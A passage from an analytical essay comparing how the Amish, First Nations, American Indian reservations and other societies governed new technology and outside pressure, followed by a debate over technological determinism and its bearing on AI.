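The Amish, a Christian people of more than 400,000 who live mostly in the United States, are known for travelling by horse and buggy. They use many modern tools and reject others only after considering their effects. The decision usually belongs to a church district of about 20 to 40 families, who live close enough to worship in one another's homes.

A new device often arrives when one member starts using it. If it causes no trouble, it may spread without any formal decision. If people are worried, they discuss its effects on family life and relations between neighbours. The district's leaders may let the trial continue for a while or ask the owner to put the device away, and they often consult the leaders of other districts. Twice a year, before communion, they present the *Ordnung*, the district's mostly unwritten rules, and the baptised men and women say whether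 they agree. If members seriously disagree, the district can postpone communion until they resolve the disagreement.

Many Amish rules let people use a technology but not own it. Most Amish may hire a driver but may not own a car. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, the church banned telephones from homes in about 1910 but later allowed several families to share one in an outdoor shed. People can call a doctor or a customer, but calls do not interrupt dinner. Such rules also make it easier to give up a technology later. A family that hires a car for long journeys still keeps horses, whereas the Skolts who bought snowmobiles soon had no draught reindeer.

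By acting together, the Amish can also obtain terms that a single farmer could not. In the 1960s, dairies began to require farmers to store milk in refrigerated tanks, which normally needed mains electricity. Amish leaders in Lancaster County accepted the tanks on condition that farmers could power them with diesel engines and that the dairies would not collect milk on Sundays.

The Amish system works partly because districts are small enough for everyone to know what their neighbours own. Members also share a faith that teaches them to put the community's wishes before their own. The Yir Yoront had strong shared beliefs too, but they had no procedure for considering a new tool and no authority over the people who were giving it away. The Amish cannot control manufacturers either, but they can discipline a member who buys something forbidden. They also depend on a tolerant wider society.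 Their non-Amish neighbours drive the cars they ride in, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's schooling after eighth grade, usually at about 14.

Members who disagree can face severe consequences. Amish people choose baptism as young adults and promise then to obey the church's rules. A baptised member who breaks them and refuses to repent may be expelled and shunned, and even close relatives will not eat at the same table as a shunned person. Disagreements can also divide a whole community. The sociologist Donald Kraybill reports that about a fifth of the Lancaster Amish left in a split around 1910, partly over the telephone. Women can vote but cannot become ministers or bishops.

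More than four-fifths of Amish children join the church when they grow up. Those who refuse baptism are generally not shunned, but they have to make their way in the outside world with only eight years of schooling. So it is hard to know how many stay because they agree with the rules and how many stay because they have nowhere else to go.

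## Self-government and wellbeing in First Nations and on US reservations

Comparing Indigenous communities in Canada and the United States can help show whether people are better off when their community makes its own rules. Hundreds of these communities live under the same national laws, generations after losing most of their land, and some now run far more of their own affairs than others. Studying a single Amish district doesn't allow this comparison, because nobody can observe the same district without its power to make rules.

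### Cultural continuity in British Columbia

The best-known Canadian research concerns youth suicide among the First Nations of British Columbia, who live in nearly 200 communities that Canadian law calls bands. The psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde came to the subject after studying how adolescents understand themselves. They had asked more than 200 young people why someone who changes a great deal is still the same person. All of them could give some reason, but more than four-fifths of a separate group of actively suicidal adolescents could not. Chandler and Lalonde concluded that people who feel no connection to their own future have less reason to protect it.

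In *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations*, Chandler and Lalonde then looked for a similar pattern in whole communities. They use "cultural continuity" to mean a community's hold on its own past and future. They also counted attempts to rebuild what had been lost as continuity, because Canadian governments had banned religious practices, suppressed languages and taken over children's schooling. The six markers they settled on had to come mainly from information that government agencies already collected.

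| Marker | What counted | Youth suicide rate in bands with it | Rate in bands without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-government | A legal right to substantial political and economic independence | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Land claims | Early steps to secure title to traditional land | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Education | Most pupils attended a school the band ran | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Health | Some direct control of health services | 89.0 | 125.1 |
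| Cultural facilities | At least one building for cultural use | 99.4 | 128.7 |
| Police and fire | Substantial control of these services | 99.0 | 123.7 |

The suicide rates are per 100,000 people aged 15 to 24 per year, from coroners' records for 1987–1992. The average was 108.4 for all young Indigenous people in the province and 24.0 for young people in general. Bands with none of the six markers had a rate of 137.5, and bands with all six had no youth suicides.

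Chandler and Lalonde, in *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations*, repeated the comparison for 1993–2000. They added two markers: local control of child and family services, and a council on which women held most of the seats. For each of the eight markers, bands that had it had lower youth suicide rates than bands that did not. Bands with all eight had no youth suicides, but more than half of all bands also had no youth suicides in each of the two periods.

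Poverty did not explain the pattern. Chandler and Lalonde ranked the bands using measures such as crowding, unemployment and schooling, and found a correlation with suicide of only .11, which was not statistically significant. Suicide rates also did not differ significantly between urban, rural and remote bands.

Most of the markers measure who makes decisions rather than how people live. For fire services, for example, the researchers mainly checked whether the band owned the firefighting equipment. This makes the study more relevant to collective agency than its title suggests, but weaker as evidence about culture.

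### Small communities and rare events

The average band had about 90 people aged 15 to 24. In a band of that size, a single case in five years produces an annual rate of about 220 per 100,000, nine times the rate for all young people in the province. The highest rate for any band was 3,636, which one case would produce in a band with five or six young people.

Chance alone could also explain why so many bands had no cases. The first study counted 97 youth suicides among 196 bands, and 111 bands had none. If the cases had fallen at random among bands of equal size, about 119 bands would have had none, and the number would be higher if some bands were much smaller than others. Chandler and Lalonde accept that some communities may have been lucky so far, but they think it more likely that these communities know something about how to prevent suicide.

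They also point out that rates differed between language groups and between tribal councils, the 29 alliances to which bands belong. But the highest rate was 3,636 among bands, 633 among tribal councils and 208 among language groups, which is the pattern one would expect if small numbers had exaggerated the differences. They report that mostly the same bands had high or low rates in both periods. That would be better evidence that the differences weren't due to luck, although very small bands would usually have no cases in either period anyway.

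The link with the markers is harder to attribute to chance. Rates fell as the number of markers rose, and a trend this clear would arise by chance less than twice in a thousand times if cases were independent, though in a small community they may not be. Self-government shows the largest difference, but that result depends on a few bands with 12 per cent of the young people. One more case among them would have raised their rate from 18 to 27. That is still far below the other bands' rate of 121, but so few bands could easily share other advantages.

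Nearly all the self-governing bands had most of the other markers too, so the study cannot separate the effect of self-government from theirs.

It also cannot show that local control prevents suicide. A community in less distress may find it easier to pursue a land claim or run a clinic, and governments may hand services to communities that already seem to be coping. Chandler and Lalonde considered this second possibility for child services, and found that bands with no suicides had slightly fewer children in care (1.1 per cent against 1.4 per cent). They also acknowledged that an unknown third factor might explain both local control and low suicide rates.

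The finding about poverty is less conclusive than it looks, because nearly all the bands were poor and only a strong relationship would show up in rates based on so few cases. The correlation with children in care, which Chandler and Lalonde did treat as significant, was only .18.

Some later summaries of the first study, including the researchers' own, overstate its results:

- **Concentration.** The later chapter says that more than 90 per cent of youth suicides in the first period occurred in less than 10 per cent of the bands. The original figures rule this out. Eighty-five bands had at least one of the 97 cases, so the most affected tenth could have had only about a third of them. For the second period, the chapter gives roughly 90 per cent in 12 per cent of the bands.
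- **Bands with no markers.** The chapter puts their rate at more than ten times the national average. The original rate of 137.5 is about six times the rate for all young people in the province, or nine times the rate for people of all ages. Wise Practices' *Strengthening Indigenous Identity*, a review of research on preventing suicide, quotes a 2006 article by Chandler and Travis Proulx that says "more than 100 times the national average".
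- **The worst-affected bands.** Both reports say that some communities had rates up to 800 times the average. The highest rate in the first study was about 150 times the provincial rate for young people.

A study of language comes closer to measuring culture itself. According to Wise Practices, Darcy Hallett, Chandler and Lalonde found in 2007 that youth suicide was rare or absent in British Columbia bands where most members could hold a conversation in an Indigenous language, and that the rate was six times higher in the other bands. This supports the earlier work but isn't an independent replication, because it covered the same province and two of its three researchers had also done the earlier work.

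Nunavut, Canada's largely Inuit Arctic territory, is a difficult case for both explanations. Inuit have been a majority of its voters since its creation in 1999, and most of them speak Inuktitut. Its suicide rate has nevertheless remained several times the national average, so neither an elected government nor a widely spoken Indigenous language is enough protection by itself.

### Self-rule and legitimate authority

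American researchers have mostly studied income. For much of the twentieth century the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs (BIA) controlled or closely supervised reservation governments. From the 1970s a policy called self-determination let tribes do more of their own governing.

The sociologist Stephen Cornell and the economist Joseph Kalt, who led the Harvard Project on American Indian Economic Development, became the best-known advocates of the policy. Their *Reloading the Dice* (2003) argues that tribes' own governing institutions are critical to development, partly because of accountability. A federal official who approves a bad project loses little, whereas tribal leaders have to face the people it harms.

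They mainly compare reservations before and after the change in policy. Kalt (2022) says that increasing numbers of tribes have become the economic engines of their regions. Equitable Growth's *Sovereignty and improved economic outcomes for American Indians* reports that real income per head almost doubled between 1990 and 2015, though large gaps with other Americans remained. But tribal casinos also spread after a 1988 federal law, and their revenues exceeded $39 billion by 2021. Some of that income results from self-rule, because tribes needed governing powers to open casinos. It also depends on location, since a reservation far from any city could have the same powers but few customers.

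A comparison between tribes avoids the problem of timing. Marginal Revolution's *Why Some US Indian Reservations Prosper While Others Struggle* (2026) describes work by economist Thomas Stratmann on 123 tribal nations, whose median household incomes range from about $20,000 to more than $130,000. Stratmann finds that the quality of institutions explains more of this range than casinos, natural resources or location. His index scores features such as property rights and clear regulation, so it measures how well a nation governs by an economist's standards rather than how much power it has. Causation may also run the other way, since richer nations can afford better courts and administrators.

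Cornell and Kalt also claim that formal institutions work better when they fit a nation's own idea of legitimate authority. The Harvard Project usually illustrates this with two reservations that had similar constitutions, each with a powerful elected leader. This system worked fairly well for the White Mountain Apache in Arizona, whose communities had traditionally followed strong individual leaders. It worked badly for the Oglala Lakota at Pine Ridge in South Dakota, who had divided authority among bands and councils. Conflict between factions at Pine Ridge helped bring about the armed occupation of Wounded Knee in 1973.

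The main difficulty is judging which form of government fits a people's political traditions without already knowing which one succeeded. Dippel (2011), in *Forced Coexistence and Economic Development*, classifies the Apache as a people of independent local bands with little sense of belonging to a single tribe. A strong tribal leader could therefore fit Apache ideas about leadership but conflict with their ideas about who belonged under one government.

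### Bands forced to share a reservation

Dippel tested a narrower version of the claim, one he could measure without judging any current government. In the nineteenth century, federal officials often put several bands of the same tribe on one reservation to free land for settlers and keep administrative costs low. Some of those bands had already shared a government, but others had always governed themselves separately.

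He compared 182 reservations, using anthropologists' records of how each tribe had governed itself and the history of which bands the government had settled where. Eighty reservations combined bands that had been independent. Average income per head on these was $8,195 in the 2000 census, against $12,198 on the rest. After allowing for casinos, land quality, population and the wealth of the surrounding area, he still puts the gap at about 30 per cent, though converting his logarithmic estimate exactly gives about 26 per cent. Another 35 reservations combined bands that were used to sharing a government, and these had no clear disadvantage.

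Dippel also made a closer comparison, limited to reservations of the same tribe. Among the Apache, for example, the Jicarilla received their own reservation, while the Chiricahua, Mescalero and Lipan had to share one. The gap was almost unchanged in this comparison.

The bands that obtained separate reservations may already have been better organised or better at negotiating, and so more likely to prosper later. One historian suggests that the Jicarilla got their own land because they resisted most. Dippel addresses this possibility using nineteenth-century mining. Officials had more reason to crowd bands together where miners wanted the land. Because North American tribes did not mine, mineral deposits should have had little to do with how well a band organised itself. In southern California, away from the gold rush, the Luiseño and Diegueño received many small reservations. Dippel found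 a similar income gap when he used only the differences in forced sharing that mining predicted.

This method depends on mining having had no other lasting effect on the tribes, but miners also brought disease and drove away game. Dippel checked the heights of about 12,000 Native Americans measured in the 1890s and found only slight signs of harm, but height does not reflect everything a mining rush did to a community.

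The timing of the gap suggests that politics was involved, though this evidence comes from only two censuses. The gap was small in 1990, and faster growth on the other reservations over the next decade accounts for two-thirds of the gap in 2000. Between the mid-1980s and early 1990s, the federal government had handed many powers to reservation governments. Newspapers also reported more internal conflict on the reservations that independent bands had to share. Dippel (2014), the published version, concludes that old divisions lowered incomes mainly by making local government worse, which harmed the local economy.

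### The vote of 1934

Federal supervision may also have lowered incomes. The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 offered tribes access to development programmes and help writing constitutions, and each tribe voted whether to accept. About two-thirds of reservations came under the Act. *Indigenous Self-Governance and Development on American Indian Reservations* (Frye and Parker, 2021) compared their long-run growth with that of the reservations that stayed out.

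Many of the new governments had constitutions, but federal officials often treated these governments as advisory bodies. The Hoover Institution's *Self-Governance Increased Long-Run Income Growth on American Indian Reservations* (2022), a summary of the research, reports that BIA involvement in tribal projects was 42 per cent higher on reservations under the Act from the 1930s to the 1970s. Tribes that rejected the Act could still write constitutions, as the Crow did in 1948. Comparing reservations under the Act with the others therefore mainly compares more federal supervision with less, and gives little evidence about whether a constitution helps.

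By 2018, after adjusting for incomes in the 1930s, income per head was 12 to 16 per cent lower in the average tribe under the Act than in the average tribe outside it. Most of the difference arose before 1980, when federal supervision was strongest.

Tribes chose whether to accept the Act, and those with weak governments or poor prospects may have been keener on federal help. Frye and Parker therefore also compared tribes that narrowly accepted the Act with tribes that narrowly rejected it. A few families could have changed the result in these votes, so the two groups should otherwise have been similar. However, few reservations had close votes, and the size of the estimate depends heavily on the method. Frye's earlier study of close votes, *The Indian Reorganization Act, Tribal Sovereignty, and Economic Development*, found that incomes in 1990 were more than 40 per cent lower under the Act.

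Independence also carried risk. Incomes varied more among the tribes outside the Act, and Frye and Parker found that these tribes were more likely to do very badly. The Hoover Institution summary suggests that federal supervision may have been a safety net for a handful of tribes. It recommends making supervision optional, so that each tribe could decide whether the protection was worth the loss of control.

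### Conflicting results

The gaps found by Dippel and by Frye and Parker developed at different times. While federal officials made most of the important decisions, tribes under the Act fell behind those outside it, but forcing independent bands to share a reservation seems to have mattered little. Once tribes gained more power, the effect of adopting the Act weakened and the shared reservations fell behind. Both results make sense if federal control held back most reservations and its removal helped mainly those whose members could govern together. In that case, transferring power to a community can be worthwhile and still do little for its income, because an outside government drew its boundaries around rival groups.

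This could help explain why differences in self-governance account for so little of the lasting income gap between bison nations and others. A government's legal right to govern is easy to record, but it is weak evidence that people accept that government.

The Canadian and American studies also measure different kinds of wellbeing. In British Columbia, communities with more local control had lower suicide rates, while poverty seemed to make little difference to those rates. The American studies mostly measure income, which leaves out much of what tribes want from development. *Development, Governance, and Culture*, a chapter on rebuilding Native nations, lists supporting ceremonies, languages, kinship and land among a nation's economic tasks, along with enabling people to provide for their families.

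Higher income has sometimes gone with less cultural continuity. Frye and Parker (2023), in *Renewing Indigenous Cultures*, studied the 77 reservations with more than 1,000 Native residents. In 1990 the richer ones tended to have fewer people who spoke an Indigenous language at home. Frye and Parker blame federal policy, which for generations had rewarded people for giving up their languages and customs. Between 1990 and 2014 the relationship reversed, and a 10 per cent rise in income went with about 5 per cent more speakers.

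Frye and Parker conclude that tribes no longer have to choose between prosperity and culture. One of their examples is the casino of the Mille Lacs Ojibwe in Minnesota, which paid for a museum with demonstrations of traditional crafts. But a correlation cannot show that higher incomes revived the languages, since an effective tribal government might have improved both. The share of people speaking an Indigenous language at home rose on only 34 of the 77 reservations, and the average fell from 24 to 17 per cent.

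## What the cases have in common, and how far societies could choose

Few of these societies kept or lost everything. Their fortunes also changed over time, so each row of the table applies to a particular date.

| Case and date | Who decides | Material base | Shared roles and standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aztec empire, 1521 | Lost | Lost | Shaken, but the evidence is thin |
| Nahua towns, about 1600 | Town affairs kept, under Spanish supervision | Partly kept | Largely kept |
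| Māori, about 1900 | Mostly lost to a settler parliament | Mostly lost | Largely kept |
| Japan, about 1900 | Kept by a narrow elite | Kept | Largely kept, though many samurai disagreed |
| Hawaiʻi, 1898 | Lost | Mostly lost | Partly kept |
| Tonga, 1905 | Mostly kept at home, lost abroad | Kept | Largely kept |
| Crow, about 1890 | Mostly lost to federal agents | Lost | Disputed |
| Yir Yoront, 1930s | Mostly kept, with older men weaker | Land kept | Strained |
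| Skolt Sámi herders, 1971 | Shifting to a few large owners | Partly lost | Little evidence |
| First Nations of British Columbia, 1990s | Varied widely | Mostly weak | Varied, with only indirect evidence |

Several of these verdicts are open to dispute, but societies usually kept or lost control of both their decisions and their land and resources, and the loss could begin with either. The Crow lost the bison and then depended on officials who could withhold rations, while Hawaiians lost their government and then the crown lands.

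Shared roles and standards lasted longer, and Nahua towns and Māori tribes kept many of theirs under foreign rule. No people in these cases clearly kept its government and land while its way of life stopped making sense. Sharp expected this to happen to the Yir Yoront, but John Taylor's later fieldwork among their neighbours suggests Sharp was wrong.

### Time, unity and control of entry

Having time to adjust before becoming dependent on outsiders seems to help, probably most when people can see what is coming and the outsiders do not find new reasons to want their territory. Māori had decades to learn to read, grow new crops and buy guns while few Europeans lived among them, whereas the Mexica had 28 months between Cortés's landing and the fall of their capital. Hawaiʻi had almost a century between Cook's arrival and the sugar treaty, and its chiefs used much of that time to build a modern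 state, but the state still fell. The Crow had lived with horses and guns for generations, but that did not prepare them for the effects of a new tanning process in Europe.

A single body able to speak for the group helped Japan and Tonga, and Māori clans suffered from having none when the musket trade began. In Hawaiʻi, however, a unified government gave a small armed group one thing to capture. The Nahua towns survived the loss of their common overlord, partly because the Spaniards found each town useful on its own. Dippel's study of American reservations suggests that a shared government can do harm if outsiders impose it on groups that used to govern themselves separately. People need to accept the body that speaks for them, but acceptance can come later, as it did in Japan and Tonga, where the governments first won their authority in civil wars.

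The Amish are the best example of a group that controls which technologies it lets in. Japan had partial control, since it had to open its ports but could still ban opium and restrict who bought foreign arms. The Yir Yoront kept out canoes but not steel axes, because their beliefs gave them no reason to object to a better version of a tool they already had. Māori clans could refuse muskets, but not safely. The Crow had nothing to refuse, since the tanneries that created the demand for hides were thousands of miles away. To control entry, a group needs authority over its own members, which the Amish have, and some protection from rivals who adopt the technology, which the United States gives them.

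### Land, knowledge, leverage and tradition

The contrast between Tonga and New Zealand supports the idea that a group should hold the resources it depends on in a form that nobody can sell piece by piece. The Skolt case also supports this, because struggling families could sell their reindeer one at a time. Japanese farmers could sell land to one another but not to foreigners, so a society may need to restrict only who can buy. Restrictions on sale don't protect land from a government that takes it, as happened to the Waikato tribes and Queen Liliʻuokalani. Common ownership of the reservation also didn't help the Crow much once the bison were gone. Restrictions on sale seem to be the best explanation for who owned the land in the long run, but a poor explanation for who kept sovereignty.

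Having the outsiders' knowledge in Japanese helped Japan's factories. Nahua clerks used writing to manage their towns, and towns without written titles had trouble defending their land. But Hawaiʻi lost its independence even though its reading public was among the largest in the world relative to its population. A people also needs its own translators. Māori chiefs read or heard the Treaty of Waitangi in their own language, but one of the outsiders had chosen the words of the Māori text.

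Many societies that got better terms did so because the newcomers needed their help. Cortés needed Tlaxcala's soldiers, early settlers needed Māori food, and the US Army wanted Crow scouts. All three lost most of their leverage when the newcomers no longer needed them. Having something outsiders want can also be dangerous if they can use it without the society's cooperation. Supplying food or soldiers required a working society, but the US Navy could use Pearl Harbor without a Hawaiian government. Leverage therefore helped most when groups used it early to obtain lasting rights. Tlaxcala did this to some extent, but the Crow's treaty did not stop the US government from taking more of their land.

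The Meiji government presented conscription and a new constitution as a return to the past, and the Nahuas fitted their old system of representation into Spanish town councils. The Crow also had a trusted way of interpreting dreams when they faced the loss of the bison. These examples suggest that being able to treat change as part of their own tradition helps people make sense of their lives. They give much less reason to think that it protects land or independence, since the Hawaiian chiefs also combined new institutions with old ones and still lost their independence. The explanation is also hard to test, because almost any successful reform looks compatible with tradition once the people who succeeded have written its history.

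Hawaiʻi had most of these seven advantages for much of the nineteenth century, including time, a unified government, high literacy and rival foreign powers to bargain with. But it also had good sugar land and the best harbour in that part of the Pacific, which foreigners wanted. Its loss of independence is therefore hard to explain by its own institutions alone.

### Zabel's lessons

Claire Zabel's forum post, *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, draws advice from the histories of Mexico, New Zealand and Australia for anyone about to meet a stronger power. It recommends that the weaker side keep the technology gap as small as possible, quickly adopt what the stronger side has, and coordinate as well as it can. If the weaker side could inflict serious losses, or would be worth more intact as a trading partner, it should make that clear early so that the other side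 has a reason to negotiate. Zabel advises doing this without violence if possible, noting that reprisals for Aboriginal resistance in Tasmania seem to have contributed to the near-destruction of the people there.

Zabel also recommends studying the newcomers' language, norms, government and internal factions. She considers this one of the more reliable measures, and at least partly within the weaker side's control. The newcomers' culture matters too, but the weaker side can do little about it. She suggests, for example, that missionaries tended to be less violent than soldiers but more determined to stamp out other religions.

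The other cases support her advice about studying outsiders fairly well. Japan studied them on a large scale, and a better understanding of British intentions would have helped the chiefs at Waitangi. The cases give less support to her advice to adopt technology rapidly. Tonga borrowed more slowly than Hawaiʻi and lost less, Māori clans that rushed to buy muskets fuelled a war that killed thousands, and most Skolt families ended up with fewer reindeer. Displaying strength can also provoke an attack, since the independence of the Waikato tribes was one reason the Crown invaded.

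Zabel's main conclusion is that, even with centuries of hindsight, she found it extremely hard to say what Moctezuma should have done. One reader disagreed, arguing that allying quickly with the Spaniards looked like a sound strategy because they were legalistic and mostly wanted trade. Zabel replied that the Spaniards also wanted plunder and forced labour, and that the Mexica could not easily have known what Cortés wanted or how Spanish law worked.

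Tlaxcala's gains probably came partly at other peoples' expense, since Cortés rewarded allies because he needed them against the Mexica. If every state had hurried to join him, he would have had less reason to reward any of them. A strategy that worked for one people may therefore work badly if every people follows it. If nobody can identify the best strategy even in hindsight, survivors should not get much credit for having chosen wisely.

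### The case for determinism

Perhaps choices mattered less than such advice assumes. Technological determinism is the view that technology and competition, more than deliberate choice, determine how societies develop. The political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a version of it in 2015. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence to AI, summarises his argument: people may be free to make uncompetitive choices locally and for a time, but economic and military competition constrains what happens on a large scale.

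The mechanism resembles natural selection. Some ways of organising a society produce more wealth or stronger armies than others. The stronger societies conquer their neighbours or frighten them into copying. After enough rounds, the survivors look alike, even if nobody wanted that result. In Japan, for example, both sides in the civil war ended up pursuing similar reforms.

The economists Levine and Modica argue in *Conflict and the Evolution of Societies* that such competition rewards "free resources", the output left after a society has fed its people, paid them enough to keep working, and met other claims such as welfare payments and the consumption of elites. Suppose one country produces 100 units a year and needs 85 of them for these purposes, while another produces 70 and needs 45. The first is richer, but it has only 15 units to spend on war, while the second has 25. In their theory,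 conflict favours the second country in the long run, even though life there may be worse.

MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe apply similar reasoning to new technology in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024). They consider every way of organising a state that existing technology allows, each with its own level of welfare and competitiveness. Rivalry removes states that fall below a minimum level of competitiveness. A new technology makes more kinds of state possible. If one of these is harsh but highly competitive, the minimum rises, and kinder states that used to survive have to change or disappear. This can happen even if the same technology also makes possible a better society than any before it.

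One of their examples is the switch from bronze to iron. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite had bronze weapons, and that elite dominated both the battlefield and society. Iron let rulers arm many more men, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Technology can therefore raise or lower welfare. MacInnes and colleagues write, in a line quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment*, that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

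*Technological Change and the International System* (2021) provides some statistical evidence that competition between states speeds adoption. Over the past two hundred years, countries took up new technology faster when power was spread among more states, which the study attributes to leaders' fear of attack or coercion. Satsuma and Chōshū, which rearmed after foreign ships bombarded them, fit this pattern.

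The boldest version comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where people can put obstacles in its way but can only delay its arrival at the bottom. One of their arguments is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

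Barnett and colleagues also compare the Aztecs with the Spaniards, who had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Both peoples had irrigation, cities with central plazas, hereditary nobles and officials who collected taxes. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear power and human cloning are weak evidence that people can refuse a technology. In their view, nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do much the same job, while cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. They think the real test is a technology that gives a quick and overwhelming advantage and has no good substitute, such as nuclear weapons. They think people may be able to delay or regulate such a technology but probably could not give it up altogether. They apply the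 argument to AI that could replace human workers entirely.

### Replies to the determinists

MacInnes presented his work with Dafoe at a July 2025 workshop about society after artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, summarised the argument that a society's institutions affect both its people's wellbeing and its ability to compete, so competition selects among institutions. He wrote in his notes that he could not tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes or is clearly wrong". Both reactions are understandable, because it is hard to deny that competition has some effect but much harder to show that it outweighs everything else.

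Liam Patell, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, answered MacInnes in the next talk. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* reports that Patell used evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through imitation, to argue that competition can sometimes settle into an equilibrium that preserves citizens' welfare, for instance when there are only two states.

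A simpler game than Patell's helps show why the number of states could matter. Suppose two governments each decide every year whether to treat their people decently or squeeze them to pay for a larger army. If both are decent, each gets 10. If only one is harsh, it gets 12 and the other gets 4. If both are harsh, each gets 6. In a single year, being harsh gives a higher payoff whatever the other government does. But if turning harsh makes the rival turn harsh permanently, a government that does so gains 2 in the first year and loses 4 in every later year. It will stay decent if it values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's.

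A truce is more likely to break when more states are involved. If each government independently has a 95 per cent chance of being patient enough to hold back, two governments will both do so about 90 per cent of the time, but twenty will all do so only about 36 per cent of the time. A truce also protects only the citizens of the states that take part. When Britain and Germany settled their Pacific rivalry in 1899, Tonga lost much of its ability to bargain.

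Historical research also gives reason to doubt that competition leads to one kind of state. Heldring (2025), in *Historical Government*, argues that early governments were diverse and that later ones went through innovation and frequent collapse rather than evolving steadily towards modern bureaucracy. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* finds that competition between states tends to produce large, decentralised empires in low-density systems and large, centralised states in high-density ones. The result therefore depends on more than technology and rivalry, although a determinist could answer that density is also a condition nobody chose.

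The comparison between Aztecs and Spaniards is a weak point in Barnett and colleagues' essay. The two peoples had developed many of the same things, but only the Spaniards had ocean-going ships, steel and horses in 1519. Each contact case arose because societies did not develop the same technology at the same time. If inventions arrive in roughly the same order everywhere but centuries apart, the gap can decide who rules whom, yet Barnett and colleagues treat it as a detail.

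The theory is also hard to disprove, because a determinist can always say that people who have refused a technology for thirty years have only delayed it. For anyone alive in those years, the delay may be what matters most, as Polanyi argued about enclosure. A single decision can also change the long run. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. If he and his superiors had believed the warning, a nuclear war might have followed and changed the course of technology for centuries.

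The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, who helped to organise the workshop, attacked the essay in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. He accepts that humanity is not very well coordinated at present, but objects that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that this will change. He argues that a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose its path through possible technologies. The historical cases give him some support. Under outside pressure, the Māori King movement, Meiji Japan and Tupou I's Tonga each created, within a generation, a larger body able to make decisions. But each united only one people, often by force, and none had to bring its strongest rivals into the agreement.

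In a rebuttal, the Cosmos Institute calls the determinist view "technocalvinism" and argues that people have steered technology before and may do so again. It also objects that believing in inevitability excuses people who speed up harmful technologies. Barnett and colleagues have an interest in the determinist conclusion, since their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join the company. That is a reason to check their evidence carefully, but it doesn't make their argument wrong.

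### Whether a technology arrives, and on what terms

Separating the arrival of a technology from the terms on which people use it clarifies much of this dispute. These terms include who may own it, how fast it spreads, who controls the supply and whether people keep the skills to manage without it. Barnett and colleagues mainly argue that people cannot prevent very powerful technologies from arriving. Even if that is true, people may be able to choose terms that make a large difference to their lives.

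The weaker societies in these cases rarely had much choice about whether new technology arrived. The main exceptions had some protection from rivals. The Tokugawa shoguns restricted foreign trade and books for more than two centuries, and nobody forced the Yir Yoront to build canoes. The shoguns could no longer keep their restrictions once American warships arrived. This fits Dafoe's argument, because Japan could keep an uncompetitive policy only until a stronger competitor took an interest.

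Societies more often chose the terms on which they accepted new technology. Ships, guns and foreign merchants reached both Hawaiʻi and Tonga, but only Tonga kept a general ban on selling land. Lancaster County's Amish accepted refrigerated milk tanks but insisted on running them without mains electricity. By 1900 Hawaiʻi and Tonga had both lost control of their foreign affairs, much as a determinist would predict, but their people had very different rights to land. Competition may therefore explain the large-scale outcome while leaving societies some choice in matters that affect people more directly.

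Nobody prevented the invention of nuclear weapons, Barnett and colleagues' strongest example, but states have agreed some limits on their spread, and only nine countries have them today. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and reports one explanation of why some agreements worked and others did not. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear technology because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted fewer nuclear states. On this account, agreements are easier to keep when the strongest parties benefit from them.

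In most of the cases, a small group chose the terms for everyone else, as the chiefs did in Hawaiʻi's land reform. Even where a society could have chosen differently, most of its members may have had no say.

### Limits of the evidence

These nine cases cannot show which institutions made the difference. Seven explanations, each either present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and nine cases cover at most nine of them. The cases also influenced one another. Tonga copied Hawaiʻi's constitution, and Britain's takeover of New Zealand alarmed the Hawaiian chiefs. Because the explanations came from these same cases, their fit with the cases is weak evidence for them.

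Disease and settlement may account for much of what institutions seem to explain. Epidemics devastated Mexico and Hawaiʻi, and settlers took most of the land in New Zealand and on the Great Plains. Japan had lived with smallpox for centuries and never faced large numbers of settlers. Tonga had few settlers and seems to have avoided the worst population losses. These two societies kept the most control, so some of what looks like the effect of their institutions may be luck. Comparisons within one country, such as those between reservations, avoid part of this problem, but they cover only the period after the outsiders had won.

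The selection of cases adds another bias, because historians know most about peoples who survived, kept records or interested literate outsiders. *No True Scotland*, an essay on the history of technology, describes a wooden tower near modern Peshawar, Pakistan, that was probably taller than almost anything in Rome but burned down completely. The historian Benjamin Breen uses such towers to illustrate how much the surviving record leaves out. Small societies that dealt successfully with outsiders may have left just as little trace.

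*No True Scotland* recommends studying a wide range of societies rather than dismissing some as too old or too simple. It also argues that a technology's effects can be easier to see in slower periods, because the next technology takes longer to arrive. That is a good reason to study cases like Cape York, but even there the steel axe came with a mission, rations and cattlemen, which makes its effects harder to isolate.

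A small set of cases can be useful even if the past doesn't predict what will happen next. It can show that a general claim is false, as Hawaiʻi does for the idea that early reform always preserves independence. Hatz finds that even comparisons between very different things can be useful, because they supply concepts, warn of policies that are likely to fail and widen the range of options people consider.

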